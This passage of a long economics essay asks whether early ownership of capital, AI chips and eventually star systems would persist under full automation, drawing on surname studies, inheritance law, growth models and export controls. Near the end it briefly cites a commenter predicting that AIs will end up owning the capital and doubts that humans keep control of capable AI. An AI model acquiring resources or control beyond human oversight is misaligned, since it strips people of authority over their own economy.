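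These estimates vary partly because of what surnames measure. Raj Chetty and co-authors have argued that distinctive surnames show how fast whole groups converge, not how fast individuals do, and Barone and Mocetti cite several later studies that contradict some of Gregory Clark's predictions. The estimates also depend on which outcome is studied. Families can recover an occupation without recovering their property, and a 5 percent difference in earnings doesn't give a family control of any particular asset. The argument about star systems depends on that kind of control, which may well fade faster than status does.

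The Georgia prizes left no trace among the sons because they came without the schooling and contacts that usually accompany wealth. Under a finders-keepers rule or an auction, new resources would go to groups that already had money and technology, adding to their inherited advantages. The slower rates for surnames are therefore probably a better guide than the Georgia prizes to how quickly a new allocation would fade.

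### What broke up large fortunes

Division among heirs is the simplest reason family fortunes shrink. If every owner has five children and divides the estate equally among them, each grandchild receives a twenty-fifth of it. Marriage between rich families recombines some of these shares, as it did in the South. Some family lines die out. Of the 181 rich and prosperous surnames in the English sample, 42 no longer appear among the deaths of 1994–2012. Owners also spend their money or invest it badly, and some of what Clark and Cummins treat as luck must be losses of this kind.

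Clark and Cummins find that wealth in England persisted just as strongly through generations that faced heavy inheritance tax as through earlier ones. The top rate was about 4 percent for people who died between 1858 and 1887 and averaged 69 percent between 1960 and 1993. These findings don't establish whether the tax weakened persistence, because few estates pay the top rate, probate records miss gifts made during life, and the last estimate is too imprecise to reveal a modest change. Still, if the tax had quickly broken the link between rich parents and rich children, the effect should be visible in these data.

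In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed wars of mass mobilisation, revolutions, the collapse of states or epidemics. The Civil War fits his account. Among white Southern households, wealth at the 90th percentile was 14 times the median in 1860 and 10 times the median in 1870. But Scheidel is writing about the gap between rich and poor, which can shrink while the same families stay on top. Ager and colleagues make this point about the South, where established families soon returned to prominence after the war.

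English monasteries avoided most of the hazards that private families face. An abbey had no heirs to divide its land and no daughters to take it into another family by marriage. Glastonbury Abbey was the richest monastery in England in the Domesday survey of 1086 and the second richest in the royal valuation of 1535. An estimate of its persistence rate from those two surveys would have been close to 1. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed every monastery in the country, some 800 religious houses, and his officials had the last abbot of Glastonbury hanged. The Crown sold much of the land to pay for wars, and the buyers included many of the gentry who sat in Parliament. Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s but had to let the buyers keep the land.

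A confiscation can therefore create a lasting new allocation, because the new owners will defend it. The case also shows a weakness in every half-life above. A holding with a small yearly risk of total loss will look permanent in most records that end before the loss.

### Legal limits on control by the dead

Medieval landlords collected payments when a tenant died or left a child as heir. Those payments stopped forever if the tenant gave his land to an abbey, because an abbey, unlike a tenant, did not die or leave heirs. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". A statute of 1279 banned gifts of this kind, although kings later sold exemptions.

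From 1285, English landowners who wanted the same permanence for their families could entail an estate, tying it to their line of descendants so that no single holder could sell it. By the late fifteenth century, holders could break an entail through a staged lawsuit. Landed families responded by persuading each heir to sign a new settlement when he came of age, often in return for an allowance, so an estate stayed together only if every generation agreed. Virginia abolished entail in 1776, and England has allowed no new entails since 1997.

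The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from a case of 1682, limits how far ahead an owner can direct property. In its classic form, the rule allows a future right to property only if that right is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner created it. In practice that allows about a century. The banker Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, tried to use the whole period by ordering trustees in his will to reinvest the income from his fortune until every male descendant alive at his death had died. Parliament, alarmed at how large such a fund might grow, restricted the practice in 1800. Thellusson's trust lasted until the 1850s, but after decades of legal costs his heirs received far less than people had feared.

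American states have since loosened these limits. South Dakota abolished the rule for trusts in 1983. Three years later, Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted a fixed sum, which a long-lived trust can shelter for as long as it exists. Other states then competed for trust business by allowing trusts that last for centuries or forever. Such a trust can keep assets together through deaths and divorces and protect them from a spendthrift heir. England still has a limit, 125 years for trusts created since 2010. None of the new perpetual trusts has yet lasted longer than the old rule would have allowed, so nobody yet knows how well they last.

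### Death, labour and politics

Many of these causes depend on owners dying, because that is when estates are divided, family lines end, inheritance tax falls due and control passes to people who did not build the fortune. Abbeys avoided all of this, and perpetual trusts may avoid most of it.

Other causes depend on a need for human work. The Black Death reduced inequality largely because surviving labourers could demand higher wages, and in the world wars, governments that needed millions of soldiers and factory workers taxed the rich heavily. Slave wealth consisted of control over other people's labour, so it disappeared when they became free. Work lets newcomers overtake old families, but it also helps dispossessed families recover. If human work were no longer needed, the rich would face fewer challengers, and anyone who lost their assets would find it much harder to regain them.

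Bad investment, confiscation and revolution can each end a fortune without death or labour playing any part. Trustees can reduce the risk of bad investment by spreading their holdings. Confiscation and revolution need only someone with enough power who wants the property, or wants its owners gone. Perpetual trusts face a milder form of the same danger, because the legislatures that permit them can change the law, as Parliament did three years after Thellusson's death.

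## Would full automation make ownership more persistent?

Under full automation, machines can do all work, so a need for human labour could no longer break up old fortunes or help families rebuild lost ones. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that unless governments redistribute heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when the transition happens, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save most and invest for the long run.

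In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. The difference depends on how easily machines can replace workers.

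### Complements and substitutes

Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors. So far capital and labour have mostly been complements, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulate capital, the return on each unit therefore falls and wages rise. If machines could run without workers, an extra machine might be worth nearly as much as the one before it.

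Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, then σ is 2. A standard formula for output, the constant-elasticity production function, is:

Y = A [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K capital, L labour, A the level of technology and a a weight between 0 and 1. If firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, then:

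capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so owners as a group receive a smaller share of income as they accumulate more capital. When σ is above 1, their share rises toward 100 percent. The table starts from a capital share of one third and changes only capital per worker.

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
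| Starting level | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 33% | 44% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 10,000 times as much | practically nothing | 33% | 76% | 98% |

Capital's share did not collapse during industrialisation, despite what the σ = 0.5 column might suggest, because technology changed too. Inventions that let one worker run more machines have the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

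### The evidence about the past

Piketty's account requires σ to have been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel cite a literature review by Knoblach and co-authors, which collected 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies dated 1961 to 2017. The review found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Trammell and Patel also point out that, among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

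The direction of invention also suggests that labour has been the bottleneck. A firm with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same work would gain ten times as much from making its robots 1 percent better as from making its workers 1 percent better. Yet most innovation has aimed to save labour. And if capital could already expand production without more workers, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

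Piketty found that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income was lower then too. Trammell and Patel suggest several other explanations for this pattern. The wars may have destroyed machines that workers still knew how to use, so that rebuilding them did not reduce returns. Governments also regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. And Matthew Rognlie found that the capital stock and capital's share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and prices.

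The last few decades are harder to interpret. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official data in which labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The economist Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview with Patel that changes in accounting might explain the apparent fall. Even if the fall is real, growing market power could have caused it without any change in σ.

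### What wages do to a family's lead

If capital's share of income rose to 100 percent, income would be as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. About half the wealth of poorer households is in their homes, which would do little to help make chips or robots.

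However, a very unequal society could still have different families at the top in each generation. A simple model connects capital's share of income to the persistence of ownership. In this model, all families earn the same wage and the same return on their wealth, and save the same fraction of their income. Saved wages then add the same amount to every family's wealth, which is a larger proportional gain for poorer families. The gap between two families' shares of total wealth therefore shrinks each year by a fraction equal to labour's share of income (after depreciation) times the growth rate of wealth.

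| Labour's share of income | Yearly growth of total wealth | Persistence rate per generation | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.64 | 39 years |
| 20% | 10% | 0.61 | 35 years |
| 1% | 10% | 0.98 | 690 years |
| 0.03% | 10% | 0.9993 | 23,000 years |
| 0 | any | 1 | the gap never closes |

Real gaps would close more slowly than in the table, because the children of rich parents tend to earn more. Still, judging by the table, a large rise in capital's share would not necessarily make ownership more persistent. If labour's share fell to 20 percent while wealth grew at 10 percent a year, newcomers would catch up about as fast as in the first row. For half of a gap to remain after 1,000 generations, labour's share would have to be a few hundredths of a percent. In the model, catching up would stop if total wealth stopped growing, because nobody would then be adding to their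 wealth.

Without wages, each family's share of wealth would stay the same as long as all fortunes grew at the same rate. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a high level, say 0.95. The highest they report for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

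### Fortunes that grow at different rates

Trammell and Patel do not expect all fortunes to grow at the same rate. Suppose one holder has 1 percent of all wealth, which grows at 10 percent a year, while the other 99 percent grows at 8 percent. The two holdings are equal when

0.01 × 1.10^t = 0.99 × 1.08^t

so t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08), or about 250 years. After another 250 years, the original positions have reversed, and the small holder owns 99 percent. Even if the small holder's wealth grew at only 8.1 percent, it would draw level in about 5,000 years, or 200 generations.

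Full automation could make the first allocation of machines easier to overturn. Any lasting difference in growth rates eventually outweighs any difference in starting wealth. Early allocation persists only if the wealth of those who start with the most keeps growing at least as fast as everyone else's.

Trammell and Patel think full automation would probably make ownership more persistent. The rich already tend to save more. Large investors can also afford research that would cost a small investor more than it earned, and Piketty found that larger US university endowments earned higher returns from 1980 to 2010. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to ordinary savers. Trammell and Patel put private firms' share of US corporate capital at 8 percent in 2000 and 19 percent now, and they expect it to keep rising as more of a company's value comes from technology that outsiders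 find hard to assess.

Today, someone without inherited money can overtake the rich by founding a company. They would lose that option too if machines that somebody already owns did the work of entrepreneurs.

Trammell has since played down the role of private companies. In the interview with Patel, he said that they make up well under 20 percent of the market value of all sizable companies, and that he expected it to keep getting easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy. But even a small difference in returns would be enough to make wealth more concentrated if it lasted. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models near-complete automation as a scenario, not a forecast, and finds that persistent differences in returns concentrate wealth at the top.

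### Heirs, countries and risk

A young person today can build wealth from wages even if her parents leave her nothing. In a fully automated economy, her wealth would depend on how much her parents had per child and how much they passed on. If one generation spent the fortune, its descendants could probably never rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to restrict their heirs more tightly, through trusts and perhaps through AI agents that follow fixed instructions. Charitable foundations could also last. US law requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

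In the interview, Patel suggests that the Rockefellers' descendants do not own far more today partly because, before index funds, an heir could not simply buy a share of the whole economy. A few companies produced most of the growth, and a family that missed them fell behind. Index funds remove much of that risk, and good AI advice could remove more.

Gaps between countries could persist in the same way. On average, the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest for the past 75 years, because they could import machines and know-how and put underused workers to better use. Trammell and Patel argue that if production no longer needs workers, each country's income per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up somewhat, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income,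 and foreigners own much of what lies in poor countries.

How much risk an owner takes also affects long-run growth. The Kelly rule gives the share of a fortune to risk to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can make the same bet repeatedly, with a 60 percent chance of doubling her stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Under the rule, she stakes 20 percent of her wealth each time, which gives long-run growth of about 2 percent per round. Staking 5 percent gives about 0.9 percent, and staking 40 percent slowly shrinks her wealth. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but only because the few investors who win every round end up with enormous fortunes. Her chance of surviving ten rounds is about 0.6 percent.

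Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and at least some people roughly follow the Kelly rule, the probability that those people own at least any given share of the world below 100% tends to 1 over time. If anyone can follow the rule, the eventual owners will be those who do, whether or not their ancestors were rich at the start. The starting allocation matters more if only the rich have access to the best investments. Patel predicts in a summary that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors will control all the galaxies, and an allocation rule can't give people patience or sophistication.

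### Resources that nobody can reproduce

Machines and chips are reproducible capital, which people can build more of, while land is a fixed resource whose total can hardly increase. Suppose two people each own half of all machines and half of all land. If only one of them saves, she can build machines until she has a thousand times as many as the other, but she will still own only half the land unless the other agrees to sell.

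Fixed resources currently earn a small share of income, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise toward 100 percent if technology matures and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Growth in machines can't continue forever. At 10 percent a year, wealth would grow about 22-billion-fold in the 250 years that the small holder in the earlier example needs to catch up.

The effect of early allocation could therefore depend on the stage of growth. While the economy is growing fast, patient savers can overtake the first owners of reproducible capital. Once land or energy becomes the main constraint, most income goes to whoever owns it by then. To stay ahead, savers who had accumulated the most machines would need to have bought fixed resources before that point, at prices that reflected other investors' expectations. Some fixed resources are still cheap. Trammell and Patel note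 that the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

The owner of a fixed resource can still lose her share, for instance by selling it to pay for consumption or dividing it among many heirs, but other people cannot shrink it by producing more of the resource. An owner who never needs to sell can keep the same share indefinitely, even if she is a poor investor. Unreached star systems would be resources of this kind, so the first division of them could be harder to reverse than the first division of robots.

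### Would labour's share really go to zero?

Persistence in the model above depends heavily on whether labour's share becomes small or practically zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent, but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task (an infinite σ) or capital that grows without limit relative to labour.

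Even when σ is above 1, growth can continue without limit only if the return on capital stays high enough to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting, perhaps with 3 to 5 percent a year. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it. The return before depreciation would then have to stay above about 33 percent, however much capital people had already built. In the production function given earlier, when σ is above 1, the return on an extra unit of capital falls toward A × a^(1/ρ) but never below it. Unless that floor is higher than the return savers require before depreciation, accumulation stops and workers keep a positive share of income.

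Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone is not enough, but his figure for obsolescence probably overstates the obstacle. A chip loses value when a better one costs the same, but the same progress lets the next dollar of saving buy more computing power, an offsetting gain that physical wear does not bring. The underlying condition, which Trammell and Patel recognise in a footnote, is that capital must be able to grow exponentially on its own, after depreciation.

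Two formal papers from 2026 analyse the path to full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* assumes that accumulating data makes capital ever more productive in every task, without any upper limit. Capital then eventually becomes cheaper than labour for almost every task, and labour's share of income cannot stay positive. Rising productivity would also eventually clear Albrecht's hurdle, but the proof is only as convincing as the assumption of unlimited improvement.

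Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself. Savings from wages finance part of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages might reduce its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from physical capital and artificial labour, such as AI systems that do human jobs, cover the cost of continuing to automate. They find that further automation can strengthen this self-financing even while lowering total output, because it shifts income toward owners. More artificial labour reduces workers' income if it is a close substitute for them, but raises their income if it is a weak substitute.

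Before breakaway, owners need workers' savings to help finance automation, and workers presumably gain claims on some of the new machines in return. Afterward, existing owners could finance all further automation from their own income, though workers might still be able to buy shares.

Albrecht also criticises the progressive global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. If savers require a fixed after-tax return, they will build less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending it instead of saving. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth. Albrecht's point about wages matters most during the transition to full automation, while most people still live on wages.

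### Demand for human work

Some people may keep earning wages because customers want a human to do the work, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He writes that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1 percent did two centuries later, because people had invented new and better-paid work. He expects people to keep valuing human company, art and imperfection. He also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone has everything they want. That reasonably answers worries about poverty, but ownership would still affect who decides how to use land, energy or stars.

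Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. In an experiment he described to Patel, people bidding real money offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. They offered much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the AI-made one.

Trammell shows how strong this effect could be in a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is

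u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to consumers. Human services then receive 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Consumers have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so another one is worth almost nothing to them.

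Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share will probably fall toward zero, partly because people keep inventing new things for machines to make. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist long ago might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend all their money on singers. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of US GDP. Human performers will also compete for people's money with other scarce things, such as beaches and natural resources, and with contests like war and marketing, where each side wants more than its rival. Watching a human performance takes time, which people might prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment. Still, Trammell told Patel that full automation's effect on capital's overall share "could go either way".

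His most important argument for persistence concerns people who never feel they have enough capital. They might want to explore the universe, spread a religion or create as many happy minds as possible. Such people would save more than anyone else and eventually own most of the wealth, so their tastes would determine most spending, even if nearly everyone else preferred human therapists and musicians. Imas objected that the great industrialists mostly ended up spending their money or giving it away. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die. Imas agreed that an owner who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Trammell and Patel predict, but doubted that people usually have such preferences.

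Even so, a saver who never stops accumulating stays rich only if other people continue to respect her property. Trammell and Patel's case of stable shares assumes that nobody suffers a shock to their wealth, and they say only that such shocks could disappear if AI makes the world more stable or gives people more control over what their heirs do. Thompson finds it implausible that humans would still control such capable AI under the property laws of 2025. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AIs will end up owning the capital because they will know more than human investors. Much smaller risks would matter too. If each holding had a 0.1 percent chance of confiscation every year, half of all holdings would be gone after about 690 years, even if machines did all the work.

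## Can an early lead in computing power become a lasting claim?

Machines that did all of an economy's work would need enormous computing power, and a few companies already own most of what exists. Their lead is becoming an initial allocation of chips, data centres, electricity supply, and shares in the companies that own or rent them.

### Who owns the chips

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI based these estimates on chipmakers' sales, company accounts and analysts' reports.

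The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the world total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling could account for much of the difference. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

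The owners of AI chips are often not their users. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the ownership notes in its *AI Chip Owners*.

| AI developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
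| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own company |

Together these five used about 30 percent of the world's total. OpenAI drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, but it owns very little of the hardware and can use the rest only while its leases last. Owners' rights are often incomplete too, because outside investors co-own some data centres and others serve as collateral for loans.

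### How long a chip keeps its value

Chips lose their value quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary. A table from theCUBE Research shows that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft wrote off their servers over three or four years in 2017 and over six years by 2024. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Amazon went back to five years for some of its equipment in 2025, citing the faster pace of technology. That change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation costs for 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate in the same year.

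These periods are the companies' own estimates, and the investor Michael Burry thinks they are too long. The National Law Review reports that he puts the hardware's economic life at two to three years, and that Nvidia replied that its customers observe four to six. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) also argues that critics underestimate how long the chips stay useful. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the end of a chip's life, because a chip can keep working for years after its revenue stops covering its costs, including electricity and capital. Even the longest estimates are short by industrial standards. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) says steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

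Albrecht's figure of 30 percent a year falls between Burry's and Nvidia's. At that rate, chips lose half their value in about two years and keep about 0.01 percent of it after a 25-year generation. At 10 percent a year, slower than anyone in this dispute suggests, they would keep 7 percent. By comparison, the lowest persistence rate for English family wealth was 50 percent.

New production also shrinks an old stock's share of the total. Suppose a company owns 25 percent of all computing power and stops buying while the world's total doubles every year. After five years it has less than 1 percent, even if all its chips still work. Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

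Yet the five American companies, the largest owners, raised their combined share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, because they kept buying chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest data-centre companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. To keep its lead, a company has to buy new chips every few years, so the lead lasts as long as its returns or willing investors can fund the next purchase.

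Shares in a company can outlast its hardware. Someone given a tenth of Google's chips in 2025 would have almost nothing by 2045, while someone given a tenth of its shares would own a tenth of whatever Google had become, less any dilution from new shares. Broad ownership of shares in AI firms would therefore probably last longer than broad ownership of chips, but only if the firms survived. If a developer rents its computing power, its shareholders also depend on the owners of the chips.

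### Growth that favours the leader

An early lead could also last because growth favours whoever is ahead. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this case for countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

Exponential growth would not allow it. Two economies of 60 and 40 that both grow by 5 percent a year keep their ratio of 1.5 forever. Davidson thinks AGI would change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. He models this with hyperbolic growth:

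dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

Here x is the size of the economy, x₀ is its starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate is kx, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If k is 0.001 per year, economies of size 60 and 40 initially grow at 6 and 4 percent a year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
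| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 13.5 | 93% |

The leader's economy becomes infinite before year 17 under the formula, so the formula can describe a period of accelerating growth but not where that growth ends. Davidson expects growth to stop at the limits of technology, and the other countries would then catch up. The lead could become permanent only if the leader used it to take fixed resources, such as energy sources in space.

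The table also assumes that the two economies don't interact. If they traded freely and grew as one economy of 100, splitting the output 60 to 40, both would initially grow at 10 percent. The larger would reach 600 in year 9 instead of year 15, but the smaller would then have 400. So a country would stop trading only if it cared more about its share than about being rich. Davidson thinks some governments might accept the delay, since a few years of slower growth, or a few weeks if growth became fast enough, may seem minor compared with dominance.

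Cutting off trade works only for a country or bloc with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter now, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson compares its prospects with those of Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and says that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would be 73 percent.

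A bloc that outgrew the others might worry about its own unity. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it monopolizes the best AI for long enough to accumulate $1 trillion of physical capital, and then has nine more months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. In the original essay, Davidson expected capital to double about once a year after AGI, and a guest on Forethought's podcast gives a similar figure for a fully automated economy.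 At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Davidson later added that AI more advanced than AGI might make faster doubling more plausible.

### How quickly followers catch up

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection, because copying is easier than inventing, as the rapid growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century showed. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

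Such secrecy looks weak at present. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

How much a four-month delay matters depends on how fast output grows. In the worked example, the follower stays eight years and four months behind the leader on the same path, and the ratio between them rises only because each year brings more growth than the last. With a delay of four months, the follower would have 500 in year 15, when the leader had 600. A short, fixed delay gives the leader a large advantage only if output is doubling every few months or faster.

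Open models are an imperfect guide to economic delays, though, because a country that downloads one still needs chips to run it and factories to make what it designs. The delay might also lengthen. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would be left to talk or defect. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

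An embargo would be a serious threat, because no country makes advanced chips alone. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that essential production steps take place in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. New plants and lithography machines take a long time to build, so he expects these countries to have considerable bargaining power while AI is advancing fastest. China faces a similar bottleneck. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, estimates that a shortage of memory chips limits domestic output of Huawei's advanced processors to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026.

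Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are also outside whichever country leads in AI. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. An American company with a monopoly might still collect most of the profit, but if several American companies competed for German customers, the factory owners could keep most of it.

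### Export controls as an allocation rule

Governments already restrict who may buy the best chips. The United States adopted its export controls for national security, but they also allocate chips by setting conditions on quantity, priority and use. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. The Federal Register text gives American customers priority and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia must also hand over 25 percent of its revenue from sales of its H200 chip to China, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

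The Commerce Department licensed the export of nearly 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. An H200 counts as about one H100, so if most were H200s, full delivery would have nearly doubled the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the licences only permit exports, and in July a senior US official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

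Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had meanwhile found they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers over the internet. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, and OpenAI was using over 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025.

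The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule tightens the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

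The controls therefore determine use as well as ownership, and they affect companies quickly. It is less clear whether they can preserve a lead. Smugglers get around them, and they encourage China to make its own chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's sales. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls. In the worked example, the follower has to stay cut off for 15 years before the ratio reaches 6. The United States published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. It loosened the rules for China in January 2026 and tightened them again that November.

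## Would property claims made today be honoured after advanced AI?

Shares in an AI company will be worth something after advanced AI arrives only if whoever holds power then still recognises them. Some people expect those shares to buy moons and galaxies one day, while others doubt that today's property rights will survive at all. If the doubters are right, the second step in the argument about early allocation fails, because nobody will keep honouring the first owners' claims.

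### What upholds a property right

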